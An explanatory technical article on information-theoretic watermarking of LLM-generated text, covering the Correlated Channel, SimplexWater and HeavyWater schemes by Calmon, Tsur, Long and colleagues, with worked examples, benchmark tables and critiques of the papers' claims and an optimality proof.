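# Flavio Calmon's information-theoretic work on watermarking text from large language models

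## How a watermark is placed in generated text and read back

A watermark for a large language model is a statistical pattern that the model's operator builds into text as the model generates it. Readers do not notice the pattern, but someone with the right secret key can test a passage for it to judge whether the passage came from that model. Flavio Calmon, an information theorist at Harvard University, published two papers with co-authors in 2025 on the mathematics of these watermarks.

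In *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to watermark a single token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. They call their scheme the Correlated Channel. They presented the work at a watermarking workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and in June 2025 at ISIT, the IEEE's information theory symposium, in Ann Arbor. Dor Tsur of Ben-Gurion University and Carol Xuan Long of Harvard are equal first authors, and Long is listed first on both the workshop version (Long, Tsur and colleagues, 2025) and the ISIT version (Long and colleagues). The other authors are Claudio Mayrink Verdun of Harvard, Hsiang Hsu of JPMorganChase, Haim Permuter of Ben-Gurion University, and Calmon.

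The same six people wrote the other paper, *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025), with Chun-Fu (Richard) Chen of JPMorganChase and Sajani Vithana of Harvard. It introduces two watermarks for text whose next word is nearly certain, such as computer code. Tsur and Long are again equal first authors, and Vithana and Calmon are equal senior authors. The final version appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference.

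Both papers assume that the program that generates the text and the program that checks it can compute the same random numbers. Calmon and his co-authors study how the generator should use those numbers to make detection as reliable as possible while harming the text as little as possible. They leave the separate problem of producing good random numbers to others.

Part of the group has since moved from detecting whether a watermark is present to hiding messages in the text. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) embeds several bytes, enough for a user ID or a model version, in a few hundred tokens. Calmon is one of its three equal senior authors.

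### Key, sampling and test

Given the text so far, a language model computes a next-token distribution, P, which assigns a probability to each of the m tokens in its vocabulary (m is often around 100,000). The software draws one token from P, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from Tsur's (2025) October talk, *Information-Theoretic Driven Watermarking of Large-Language Models*, "The" is followed by "sky", and "The sky" is followed by "is". To add a watermark, the operator replaces the ordinary random draw with one that depends on a secret key. The operator needs access to P but not to the model's weights.

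Tsur and colleagues describe a watermark in three parts, beginning with a random value that the detector can reproduce. The generator combines some of the preceding tokens with the secret key through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a scrambled-looking number. That number seeds a random number generator, whose output is the side information, S, one of k possible values. In one simple version, the seed is the smallest ID number among the last h tokens, multiplied by the key. Anyone with the text and the key can recompute S at every position, but without the key S looks like noise. If an editor changes a word, the detector may compute the wrong S wherever that word falls within the last h tokens, so a larger h makes the watermark easier to damage.

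The generator and detector share a score function, f, a fixed table with one row for each token and one column for each value of S. Once the generator has S = s, it looks up column s and draws the next token from an altered distribution, P(x | s), which raises the probability of tokens that score high in that column.

Detection is the last part. For a text of n tokens, the detector recomputes s₁, …, sₙ, looks up the score of each token, and declares the text watermarked if

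(1/n) Σ f(xₜ, sₜ) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. In text from another source the tokens have nothing to do with S, so the average settles near the score that chance alone would give. Watermarked text scores higher. The difference between the two expected scores, per token, is the detection gap. A high τ protects human writers from false accusation, at the price of missing more watermarked text.

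The detector has the text and the key but not P. To recompute P, it would have to run the original model on the original prompt, which someone checking a student's essay seldom has. Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of P. As Tsur and colleagues point out in *Optimized Couplings*, a detector with P could run a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the text is with and without the watermark. Without P, the detector needs a score table that works whatever the model predicted.

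### Three earlier schemes

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the first watermark for language models in 2023, commonly known as the red-green list. The side information is a string of m coin flips, one for each token in the vocabulary, that sort the tokens into a green list and a red list. The generator multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. A green token scores 1 and a red token 0, so the detector counts green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text.

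The problem is that this distorts P. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the factor is e², about 7.4. If only the likelier token is green, its probability rises to 0.985. If only the other token is green, it falls to 0.55. Averaged over the four ways of colouring the pair, the likelier token is chosen 83% of the time instead of 90%. The text therefore differs from what the model would otherwise have produced, and its quality may drop.

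Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a scheme without this drift in a 2023 talk. For each token x, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number uₓ between 0 and 1. The generator converts it into Gumbel noise, −log(−log uₓ), adds the noise to log P(x), and outputs the token with the largest total. The choice is therefore fixed for anyone who has the key and the preceding tokens. But when the uₓ are random, token x is chosen with probability exactly P(x), a standard result called the Gumbel-max trick, so over many positions each token appears as often as it would without the watermark. The detector recomputes uₓ for each token in the text. In watermarked text, more of these numbers lie near 1 than would by chance.

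SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. The generator draws a batch of candidate tokens from P, and the key gives each candidate a score for every round. In each round, the candidates are split into small groups and the highest scorer in each group advances. The generator outputs the last one left. With pairs and three rounds, this takes eight candidates. Tsur and colleagues used a version with 15 rounds and scores of 0 or 1 as a benchmark. A formula gives the winning probabilities directly, so the generator doesn't have to draw 32,768 candidates for every token. Members of the public have also used SynthID-Text in extensive real-world tests run by its developers.

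### Couplings and distortion-free watermarks

In Aaronson's scheme, the key decides every word, yet the probabilities stay the same. A smaller example shows how this is possible. Suppose the model gives "blue" and "clear" a probability of one half each after "The sky is", and S is 1 or 2 with equal chance. In the score table, "blue" scores a point when S = 1, "clear" scores a point when S = 2, and the other pairings score zero. A generator that ignores S earns a point half the time. A generator that writes "blue" when S = 1 and "clear" when S = 2 earns a point every time, so the detection gap is 1 − ½ = ½. Someone without the key still sees "blue" and "clear" half the time each.

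This arrangement is a coupling: a joint distribution of token and side information that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. Sampling from a coupling makes a watermark distortion-free, which means that the altered distributions average out to the original one:

Σₛ P(s) · P(x | s) = P(x) for every token x.

The Gumbel watermark satisfies this condition, and so does SynthID-Text in the version that Tsur and colleagues tested. The red-green list does not.

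A "distortion-free" watermark preserves the model's token distribution only on average over fresh values of S. For any single value of S, the distribution can change completely, as in the example with "blue" and "clear", where S fully determines the token. If the same few tokens recur in a text, the hash returns the same S and the generator favors the same tokens again, which can produce visible repetition. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark whenever the last four tokens have already occurred together. In their proofs, Tsur and colleagues assume that S is uniform and independent at every token, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their framework.

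### Why predictable text leaves little room

Tsur's talk gives `print("hello` as an example of predictable text: the next token is almost certainly `world`. Say that the model gives `world` a probability of 0.9 and `there` 0.1. Keep the score table from before, with a point for `world` when S = 1 and a point for `there` when S = 2. The best coupling then looks like this:

| Token | S = 1 | S = 2 | Total |
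|---|---|---|---|
| `world` | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| `there` | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When S = 1, the generator always writes `world` and scores a point. When S = 2, only `there` would score, but its overall probability is just 0.1, so the generator still has to write `world` four times out of five. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, against 0.5 for unwatermarked text, so the detection gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. In general, if the likelier of two tokens has probability p, the gap with this table is 1 − p. At p = 1, no table could produce a gap, because the model writes the same token whatever the value of S.

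As the choices become more lopsided, the length of text needed for detection grows faster than the signal weakens, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose the detector must reach a score that unwatermarked text would reach once in a thousand times. It needs about 10 tokens if every choice is an even split, about 240 if every choice is 0.9 against 0.1, and about 24,000 at 0.99 against 0.01, which is longer than most programs anyone would want to check.

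A generator can recover some signal by tilting, which means raising the probability of high-scoring tokens beyond what a coupling allows, as the red-green list does. Tilting is risky in code, because an unlikely token may be a bug. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues found a related problem in *How good is post hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing*, where they add watermarks to existing text by having a model rephrase it. They report strong detectability on Wikipedia articles and books but had more difficulty with code, which they attribute to its stricter correctness constraints.

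Calmon and his co-authors cannot know which P a model will produce at a given position, so they design for the worst distribution in which no token has a probability above λ, the top-token bound. This bound is a min-entropy constraint, which requires −log₂ maxₓ P(x), a measure of how hard the next token is to guess, to be at least −log₂ λ. That minimum is 1 bit at λ = 0.5 and only 0.15 bits at λ = 0.9. A larger λ allows more predictable distributions and makes the design problem harder. For λ between one half and one, the worst case has just two possible tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, so the simple `print` example is relevant to the general design problem.

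Such lopsided distributions are typical. Tsur and colleagues recorded the next-token distributions of three open models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, while the models answered financial questions and completed code. In about 90% of the distributions, a single token had at least half of the probability. For Llama2-7B, this was true of 90% of the distributions on the questions and 93% on code.

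By this measure, answers in plain English are nearly as predictable, token by token, as code, and Tsur asks on one slide, "Are all texts potentially low-entropy?" The measure is coarse, however, because it groups a token at 0.55 with one at 0.999, and these are very different situations for a watermark. Code probably has more tokens near 0.999, but the percentages don't show this. The three models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the share could be different in today's leading models. Even so, the measurement supports the range of λ that Tsur and colleagues chose for *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, from one half up to one. With a λ below one half, their theorems would have excluded about nine in ten of the distributions that these models produce.

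## The best watermark for a single token

Most watermarks for language models treat each token separately, so Tsur and colleagues study a single token in *Optimized Couplings*. Small gains in the signal per token matter because the detector's error falls exponentially with the length of the text, and a stronger signal makes it fall faster.

### Alice, Bob and Charlie

The setting is a guessing game with three players. Alice, who generates the text, flips a fair coin. On tails she draws a token from the model's next-token distribution P, and on heads she draws it from the watermarked distribution P(x | s). Bob, the detector, sees the token and the side information S and guesses how the coin fell. Charlie knows how the watermark works but doesn't have S, so he must make the same guess from the token alone.

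The detection probability, R_d, is the chance that Bob guesses right, and the perception probability, R_p, is the chance that Charlie does. If both use the best possible test, then

R_d = ½ + ½ · TV(P(x | s)P(s), P(x)P(s))

R_p = ½ + ½ · TV(P̄(x), P(x)),

where P̄ is the watermarked distribution averaged over S. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Alice wants R_d to be high and R_p to be ½, the score of a blind guess. A coupling gives her the second of these automatically, since it makes P̄ equal to P.

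The fair coin gives equal weight to a false accusation and a missed watermark. For other weightings, Tsur and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the E_γ divergence, the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all sets of outcomes A, where γ depends on the relative weight of the two errors. At γ = 1 it is the total variation distance. Calmon, Shahab Asoodeh and Mario Diaz published a paper in 2020 on how this divergence contracts and what that means for privacy. Differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person, is a bound on the same divergence.

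How well Bob can detect the watermark depends on how much distortion Alice accepts. If she accepts none, R_d cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2k), where k is the number of values of S. If she accepts any amount, she could always write the least likely token in the vocabulary. Bob would then almost never be wrong, but Charlie would almost never be wrong either, and the text would be gibberish. Between these extremes, the optimization problem is non-convex and there is no general formula for its solution, so Tsur and colleagues solved small cases numerically.

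### The Correlated Channel

Those limits assume that Bob knows P, which he normally doesn't. Tsur and colleagues therefore give him a simpler test, in which he only checks whether two labels match. Their scheme, the Correlated Channel, goes through these steps for every token:

1. Alice and Bob use shared random numbers to split the vocabulary into k lists of equal size. Charlie may see the lists.
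2. They draw S, a secret number from 1 to k, each with equal chance.
3. Alice adds up the probabilities in each list, which gives her totals p₁, …, p_k.
4. She couples S to the list of the next token so that the two match as often as possible. The highest achievable probability of a match is Σ min(1/k, pᵢ).
5. Given S, she picks a list according to this coupling and draws a token from it in proportion to P.
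6. Bob looks up the token's list and declares the token watermarked if the list number equals S.

The coupling preserves P under every split, so Charlie gains nothing from seeing the lists.

The split is redrawn at random for each token because a fixed split would not work. Suppose that `world` and `there` are always in the same list. When the model is choosing between these two, the next token's list is already determined. S then matches it with probability 1/k, with or without a watermark, so Bob learns nothing. Every fixed split has pairs like this, and a worst-case design has to assume that the model will face such a choice. Redrawing the split keeps any pair from staying in the same list for long.

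### A token with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25

Suppose there are two lists, and the model gives a token in one list a probability of 0.75 and a token in the other 0.25. Half the time, S points to the likely token's list, and Alice always writes that token. When S points to the other list, she writes either token with equal probability. The likely token therefore appears with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the same probability the model gave it.

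On watermarked text, the list matches S with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. On ordinary text, it matches half the time by chance. Bob is therefore right 75% of the time on watermarked text and 50% of the time on ordinary text, so R_d = 0.625. If the two tokens share a list, he can only guess, and R_d = 0.5. In a large vocabulary, the two tokens are about equally likely to share a list or be on different ones, so the average R_d is 0.5625.

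This agrees with the general result. For two lists and a top-token bound λ of at least one half, Tsur and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed detection probability is

R_d = 3/4 − (mλ − 1) / (4(m − 1)),

which is close to 3/4 − λ/4 when the vocabulary size m is large. At λ = 0.75 that is 0.5625 again.

The proof uses the fact that, for any given split, Bob's loss is a convex function of P. The worst P is therefore an extreme one, which gives as many tokens as possible the maximum probability λ. When λ is above one half, one token has probability λ and another has probability 1 − λ. The designer can then influence only the chance that these two tokens land in different lists, which is highest when the lists are equally long.

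Equal lists are slightly awkward to generate, and Tsur and colleagues show that labeling each token independently at random works nearly as well. The difference is at most 2k⌈1/λ⌉/m, or less than 0.0001 in this example with a vocabulary of 100,000. It matters only in toy problems, such as one with ten equally likely tokens, where equal lists gave a detection probability of 0.75, matching the numerical optimum, and independent labels gave about 0.70.

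### The ceiling of 3/4 and the effect of more lists

With two lists, Bob can be right at most 3/4 of the time on a single token, even if watermarked tokens always match. Ordinary tokens still match half the time, so he is right on every watermarked token but only half of the others. With more lists, ordinary tokens match less often, and the maximum rises to 1 − 1/(2k) for k lists.

It is tempting to conclude that k should be large, and Tsur and colleagues report that detection improves as k grows, with diminishing returns. For predictable text, however, their own theorem implies that it eventually gets worse. With a large vocabulary and λ of at least one half, their formula reduces to

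R_d = ½ + ½ · (1 − 1/k) · min(1/k, 1 − λ).

For the 0.75/0.25 example, this gives:

| Number of lists, k | Ceiling | Average R_d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.580 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.545 |

The reason is that S points to any particular list only 1/k of the time. Once 1/k falls below 1 − λ, Alice has fewer chances to steer towards the unlikely token than its probability would allow her to use. The best k is therefore around 1/(1 − λ). In one simulation, Tsur and colleagues used probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and saw steady improvement from k = 2 to k = 5, but by this formula the improvement should stop at exactly k = 5.

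Tsur and colleagues leave the general theory of longer texts to future work, but bound the error for independent tokens from one distribution. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the two are always in different lists, the best test is wrong less than 1% of the time after 50 tokens. They also simulated texts of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 20. At λ = 0.5, the Correlated Channel outperformed the red-green list at every strength they tried. At λ = 0.8, the stronger red-green settings did better, though unlike the Correlated Channel they distort the text.

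### Tests on a language model

Tsur and colleagues then compared the two schemes on six tasks from WaterBench, a benchmark that Shangqing Tu and colleagues published in 2023. A red-green list of strength δ boosts green tokens by a factor of e^δ, which is about 2.7 at strength 1 and 20 at strength 3. The first number in each cell below is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of matches (or green tokens) exceeds the count expected by chance. The second is WaterBench's quality score for the task. Higher is better for both.

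| Task | Quality without watermark | Correlated Channel, k = 2 | Correlated Channel, k = 3 | Red-green, strength 1 | Red-green, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge understanding | 32.76 | 0.64 / 31.00 | 0.05 / 33.20 | 1.38 / 30.00 | 1.51 / 26.58 |
| Knowledge memorization | 5.84 | 0.66 / 5.21 | 0.58 / 5.85 | 0.64 / 5.60 | 1.46 / 4.72 |
| Finance questions | 21.35 | 2.48 / 21.32 | 2.95 / 21.16 | 1.58 / 21.51 | 4.33 / 21.10 |
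| Long-form questions | 21.88 | 3.39 / 21.17 | 4.20 / 21.76 | 2.58 / 21.32 | 5.87 / 21.04 |
| News summaries | 26.18 | 1.63 / 25.86 | 2.20 / 26.07 | 1.40 / 26.45 | 3.37 / 25.38 |
| Code completion | 51.51 | 1.72 / 46.11 | 0.72 / 46.44 | 1.09 / 47.03 | 2.55 / 40.68 |

Tsur and colleagues summarize these results too favourably. With k = 3, the Correlated Channel matches or exceeds red-green at strength 1 on three of the six tasks (finance questions, long-form questions and news summaries), not on all of them as they write. On knowledge understanding, its z-score is almost zero. The version with two lists does better, with a higher z-score than red-green at strength 1 on five of the six tasks, although one of those differences is very small. They also call the z-scores for k = 2 statistically significant, but only three of the six exceed 1.64, the usual 5% threshold.

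Red-green at strength 3 has the highest z-score on every task, but it lowers quality, most visibly by six points on knowledge understanding and nearly eleven on code. On the other three long-answer tasks the loss is under one point, so an operator who cared mainly about detection might well prefer it there.

The claim that the Correlated Channel causes virtually no loss in quality is also weakest for code. The code score falls from 51.51 to about 46 with either number of lists, slightly below red-green at strength 1. The drop could come from repeated values of S, since code is very repetitive, or from chance, since the table has no error bars.

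The other measure of quality is perplexity, roughly how improbable the text is under a model, and the Correlated Channel with k = 3 has the lowest perplexity on every task. This is weak evidence of quality, because Tsur and colleagues calculate perplexity from the watermarked distribution with S known, and a strong coupling makes each token more predictable given S. If S determined each token completely, perplexity would be at its minimum regardless of the text's quality.

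Tsur and colleagues report the WaterBench results in the preprint they posted on 13 May 2025, but these results may not have been in the version either conference accepted. In both the workshop abstract and the abstract of the six-page ISIT paper, they mention a numerical comparison with the theoretical optimum but no test on a language model.

### Other definitions of the best watermark

Tsur and colleagues optimize the watermark for one token, weigh both errors equally and allow only a match test. The best watermark depends on these choices. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) treat watermarking as maximizing an expected score under a limit on distortion, and find that many existing schemes are optimal, each under its own version of that limit.

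An older line of work starts from the false-alarm rate. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, derived the most powerful watermark for a given rate of false alarms. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, went on to optimize the generator and the detector together. They require the false-alarm rate to stay below α for every possible human text. Without distortion, the lowest possible rate of missed watermarks is then

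Σ max(P(x) − α, 0),

where the sum runs over whole texts x rather than single tokens.

In the 0.75/0.25 example with two lists, Bob's match test flags half of all ordinary tokens, so α = 0.5. The formula then gives a minimum miss rate of 0.25 for a single token. The Correlated Channel achieves this when the two tokens are in different lists, but it misses half of the watermarked tokens when both are in the same list, so its average miss rate is 0.375. He et al. avoid these unfavorable splits by letting the side information adapt to P. Their practical algorithm does this with a surrogate language model, without access to the original.

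Over a whole text the difference is much larger. If α is 1%, their formula allows a watermark that is never missed after only 17 independent choices of this kind, because by then even the most probable text has a probability below 1%. The Correlated Channel needs nearly 90 tokens to catch half of watermarked texts at the same false-alarm rate. But the 17-token scheme is only theoretical. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* that their optimal constructions work on entire sequences, whereas a language model writes one token at a time. They also prove that adapting the side information does not lower the minimum miss rate compared with a suitable fixed choice. Adapting it does, however, allow a simple detector that doesn't need to know P.

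The method most similar to the Correlated Channel has a different purpose, to survive editing. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that converts each token into a string of 16 to 18 bits and couples those bits to a secret codeword. If a bit is 1 with probability q, it matches the codeword with probability 1 − |½ − q|, as in the Correlated Channel with two lists. Tsur and colleagues acknowledge this precedent; their contribution is to find the best random split and prove its guarantees.

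Chao and colleagues add redundancy to the codeword so that the detector can recover the message even when some bits are wrong. They tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B with texts of 150 tokens and a p-value threshold of one in a million. It detected 80% of unedited texts, compared with 86% for a red-green list at strength 2. After they replaced a fifth of the tokens at random, their scheme detected 59% and the red-green list 50%. When the same model paraphrased the texts, the rates were 38% for their scheme and 32% for the red-green list.

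## SimplexWater and HeavyWater, two watermarks for predictable text

In the Correlated Channel, the detector can only check whether a token's list number equals S. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur and colleagues drop that restriction and design the whole score table, looking for the one that works best when the next word is nearly certain.

### The detection-gap problem

The order of the choices matters. The designer fixes the score table f before any text exists, so f cannot depend on the prompt or on the model's predictions. The model then produces P. The designer has no control over P and prepares for the worst one that λ allows. The generator chooses last: it knows both f and P, and picks the best coupling for them. In symbols, the problem is

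D_gap = max over f · min over P · max over couplings of ( E_wm[f(X,S)] − E_0[f(X,S)] ),

where E_wm and E_0 are the expected scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text. S is uniform over its k values.

The last step is an optimal transport problem. A transport plan distributes the probability that P gives each token among the values of S, so that each value receives exactly 1/k. Each unit of probability moved from token x to value s adds f(x, s) to the plan's total, and the generator looks for the plan with the highest total. E_0 is the same for every plan, so the generator only has to maximize E_wm.

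For a fixed table, the best achievable gap is concave in P, because a mixture of two distributions can use the same mixture of their couplings. So when λ is at least one half, the worst case is the same as for the Correlated Channel, with one token at probability λ and another at 1 − λ.

### One algorithm for both watermarks

SimplexWater and HeavyWater differ only in the score table. Otherwise the generator goes through the same steps:

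1. Before generation starts, it builds the score table. The detector builds an identical copy.
2. For each new token, it takes P from the model and keeps only the smallest set of tokens that holds 99.9% of the probability.
3. It solves the transport problem, which gives a joint probability P(x, s) for every token and every value of S.
4. It computes the current s from the key and multiplies column s by k, which gives P(x | s).
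5. If the operator wants a stronger signal, it tilts P(x | s) towards high-scoring tokens.
6. It draws the token.

An exact solution in step 3 would be slow, so Tsur and colleagues use Sinkhorn's method, a standard approximation. It adds ε times the entropy of the coupling to the expected score. In the coupling that maximizes this sum, the entry for x and s is exp(f(x, s)/ε) multiplied by one factor for its row and one for its column. To find these factors, the program rescales each row to sum to P(x), then each column to sum to 1/k. Rescaling the rows changes the column totals and vice versa, so the program repeats both steps until the row totals are within 0.00001 of P. Each round takes on the order of m × k operations. A smaller ε brings the result closer to the true optimum but needs more rounds, and Tsur and colleagues chose ε = 0.05.

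### SimplexWater: scores of 0 and 1

Suppose first that every score is 0 or 1. Each token's row in the table is then a string of k bits. If two tokens have the same row, a choice between them can never change the score, so it carries no signal. Rows that differ in many places leave the generator more to work with. The number of places where two strings differ is their Hamming distance, d, and for λ of at least one half Tsur and colleagues state that

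D_gap = max over f · min over pairs i ≠ j of (1 − λ) · d(fᵢ, fⱼ) / k.

This is a classic problem in coding theory, where engineers space codewords far apart so that a receiver can tell them apart despite errors. The Plotkin bound, from 1960, limits how far apart m codewords can all be, and a counting argument proves it. If w of the m codewords have a 1 in some column, then w(m − w) pairs differ there, which is at most m²/4. Adding up the k columns and dividing by the m(m − 1)/2 pairs gives an average distance of at most km/(2(m − 1)), and the closest pair cannot be further apart than the average. The detection gap would therefore be at most

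m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1)).

Simplex codes reach the Plotkin bound because all their codewords are equally far apart. SimplexWater scores token x against side information s by writing both numbers in binary and counting the positions where both have a 1. The score is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. S takes m − 1 values. In his talk, Tsur shows the smallest useful case, which has four tokens with the codewords 000, 101, 011 and 110, any two of which differ in exactly two places.

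Say that the model gives the token with codeword 101 a probability of 0.75 and the token with codeword 000 a probability of 0.25. The best coupling is:

| Codeword | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 000 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

When S is 1 or 3, the generator always writes the first token and scores a point. When S is 2, neither token scores, and the generator writes the first one a quarter of the time. The expected score is 2/3. Unwatermarked text would score 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2, so the gap is 1/6, which equals the bound for m = 4.

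The first token needs a probability of at least 2/3 here to fill both of the columns where it scores. Tsur and colleagues assume this in their proof. With 100,000 tokens the threshold falls to 0.500005, so the assumption adds almost no restriction in practice.

The Correlated Channel with two equal lists has the same gap on average. Two of four tokens land in different lists with probability 2/3. The gap is 1/4 when they do and zero when they share a list, so it averages 1/6. The general formula, m(1 − λ)/(2(m − 1)), is also the same. If this were the limit for 0/1 scores, SimplexWater could not improve on the earlier scheme's guarantee.

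### An error in the optimality proof

Tsur and colleagues conclude that SimplexWater is optimal among all watermarks with 0/1 scores. The four-token example shows that their theorem is slightly wrong in two ways.

If the probabilities are swapped, so that 000 has 0.75 and 101 has 0.25, the generator can arrange to write 101 only when that token scores, for an expected score of 1/4. Unwatermarked text gets 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/6, so the gap is 1/12, half of what the theorem guarantees. The formula in the proof would put all 0.75 of the likely token's probability on S = 2, but S = 2 has a probability of only 1/3. This is a minor problem for real vocabularies, because the true guarantee is (m − 2)/m times the claimed one, and that factor is close to 1 when m is large.

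The other error is larger, and it favors SimplexWater. When token 101 has probability 0.75 and token 011 has probability 0.25, the generator writes 011 only if S = 2, the one case where 011 scores and 101 does not. The expected score is 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, against 2/3 for unwatermarked text, so the gap is 1/4. Every pair among 101, 011 and 110 gives the same gap. A table with only these three tokens therefore guarantees a gap of 1/4 at λ = 0.75, which exceeds the supposed maximum of 3/16 for m = 3.

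The proof makes a mistake about the columns where two codewords differ. It assumes, as the worst case for every pair, that the likely token scores in all of these columns. But the table determines which token scores in each column, and in a simplex code one token scores in all the differing columns only when the other has the all-zero codeword. For any other pair, each token scores in half of them.

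In a large simplex code, any two codewords other than the all-zero one have each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 in about a quarter of the columns. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the generator can write the unlikely token exactly when it is the only one of the two that scores. The expected score is then 3/4, compared with 1/2, and this gap of 1/4 is twice the bound.

If the designer leaves the all-zero codeword unused, the guaranteed gap is about 1/4 for λ up to 0.75 and exactly 1 − λ above that. No 0/1 table can guarantee more than 1 − λ, because the unlikely token adds at most 1 − λ to what the likely token would score alone, and if the likely token has the lower average score, unwatermarked text scores at least as high on average as the likely token alone. So for λ of 0.75 or more, a simplex code without the all-zero codeword is optimal, with double the guarantee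 that Tsur and colleagues claimed. Leaving out one codeword is easy because 100,000 tokens need 17-bit numbers, which provide 131,072 codewords.

This also explains how SimplexWater improves on the Correlated Channel. The Correlated Channel draws a split first and then couples within it, so whenever two tokens are in the same list, the unlikely one doesn't help. SimplexWater couples over all values of S at once, so it can use the unlikely token only for the values where it helps.

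### Tilting

Both schemes are distortion-free until the operator turns on tilting. In SimplexWater, a tilt of strength δ, between 0 and 1, multiplies P(x | s) by 1 + δ for tokens that score 1 and by 1 − δ for tokens that score 0, then rescales the column to sum to one. HeavyWater does the same, but uses 1 + δ for tokens with positive scores and 1 − δ for tokens with negative scores.

In the last example, with 0.75 on 101 and 0.25 on 011, the generator writes 011 75% of the time when S = 2. A tilt of δ = 0.2 raises that to 0.9/1.1, or about 82%. The overall probability of 011 rises from 25% to 27%, and the detection gap rises from 0.25 to 0.27. In the earlier pair, 101 and 000, tilting changes nothing, because the coupling never leaves a choice between a token that scores and one that doesn't. A token with zero probability under the coupling for the current s still has zero probability after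 tilting, so tilting is gentler than the red-green list, which boosts green tokens in P itself.

### HeavyWater: random scores

Tsur and colleagues tried simplex codes with more than two score levels, but the gain was marginal, and maximizing the Hamming distance no longer maximizes the differences in score. For HeavyWater, they instead fill the table once, before generation, by drawing every entry independently from a continuous distribution. They then shift and scale each row to have mean 0 and variance 1. The table can have any number of columns, k, and they use k = 1,024.

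The Gumbel watermark is a limiting case, as the dual of the transport problem shows. The dual assigns each token x a number αₓ. For every s, the generator writes the token with the highest value of f(x, s) − αₓ, and these numbers are set so that each token is chosen for a share P(x) of the values of s. If the scores f(x, s) come from a Gumbel distribution and k grows without limit, αₓ becomes −log P(x) and the rule is the same as in Aaronson's scheme.

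In this limit, S determines the token completely. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* proves more generally that, with continuous scores, some optimal watermark always has this property if the distortion constraint applies only to the average distribution.

The detection gap for Gumbel scores has a simple form. The winning total of noise plus log P(x) has the same average as a single Gumbel variable. The noise of the chosen token must therefore exceed that average by the mean of −log P(x), which is the entropy of P:

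gap = H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, this is 0.56, or 0.44 standard deviations of the Gumbel distribution. The supposed limit for 0/1 scores is a gap of 1/8 with a standard deviation of 1/2, or 0.25 standard deviations. To reach an expected z-score of 3.09, the one-in-a-thousand level, the detector would need about 50 tokens with Gumbel scores and 153 at that limit. But SimplexWater reaches 0.5 standard deviations on pairs without the all-zero codeword, so it needs only about 38 tokens. At this λ, good 0/1 scores therefore require fewer tokens than Gumbel scores.

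According to *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026), Aaronson's own detector adds up −log(1 − u) over the tokens in the text, where u is each token's keyed random number. The Gumbel score is instead −log(−log u). For token probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, Aaronson's version has a gap of about 0.42 standard deviations.

### Do heavier tails detect better?

Tsur and colleagues derive the gap for any score distribution when k is large. Take the two worst-case tokens and let Δ be the difference between two independent scores. The generator ranks the columns by how far the unlikely token is ahead, and writes it in the top share 1 − λ. If Q(u) is the value that Δ stays below with probability u, the gap approaches

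∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − λ to u = 1.

Since Δ is symmetric around zero, the middle of this integral cancels, leaving 1 − λ times the average of the largest 1 − λ fraction of differences. When λ is near 1, only rare and extreme differences contribute. Tsur and colleagues conclude that a heavier tail gives a larger gap, and choose a lognormal distribution, in which the variable's logarithm is normally distributed.

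The table below applies the formula to scores with unit variance, so the gaps are in standard deviations per token. The lognormal distribution has a log-standard-deviation of 1.

| Score distribution | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips (0 or 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Gaussian | 0.564 | 0.449 | 0.248 | 0.038 |
| Gumbel | 0.540 | 0.438 | 0.253 | 0.044 |
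| Exponential | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.261 | 0.049 |
| Lognormal | 0.397 | 0.350 | 0.242 | 0.064 |

Heavy-tailed scores help when the next token is nearly certain. At λ = 0.99, reaching a z-score of 3.09 takes about 2,300 tokens with lognormal scores, 5,000 with Gumbel scores and 24,000 with coin flips. But lognormal scores are the worst of the five at λ = 0.5, and they are still slightly worse than Gumbel scores at λ = 0.9.

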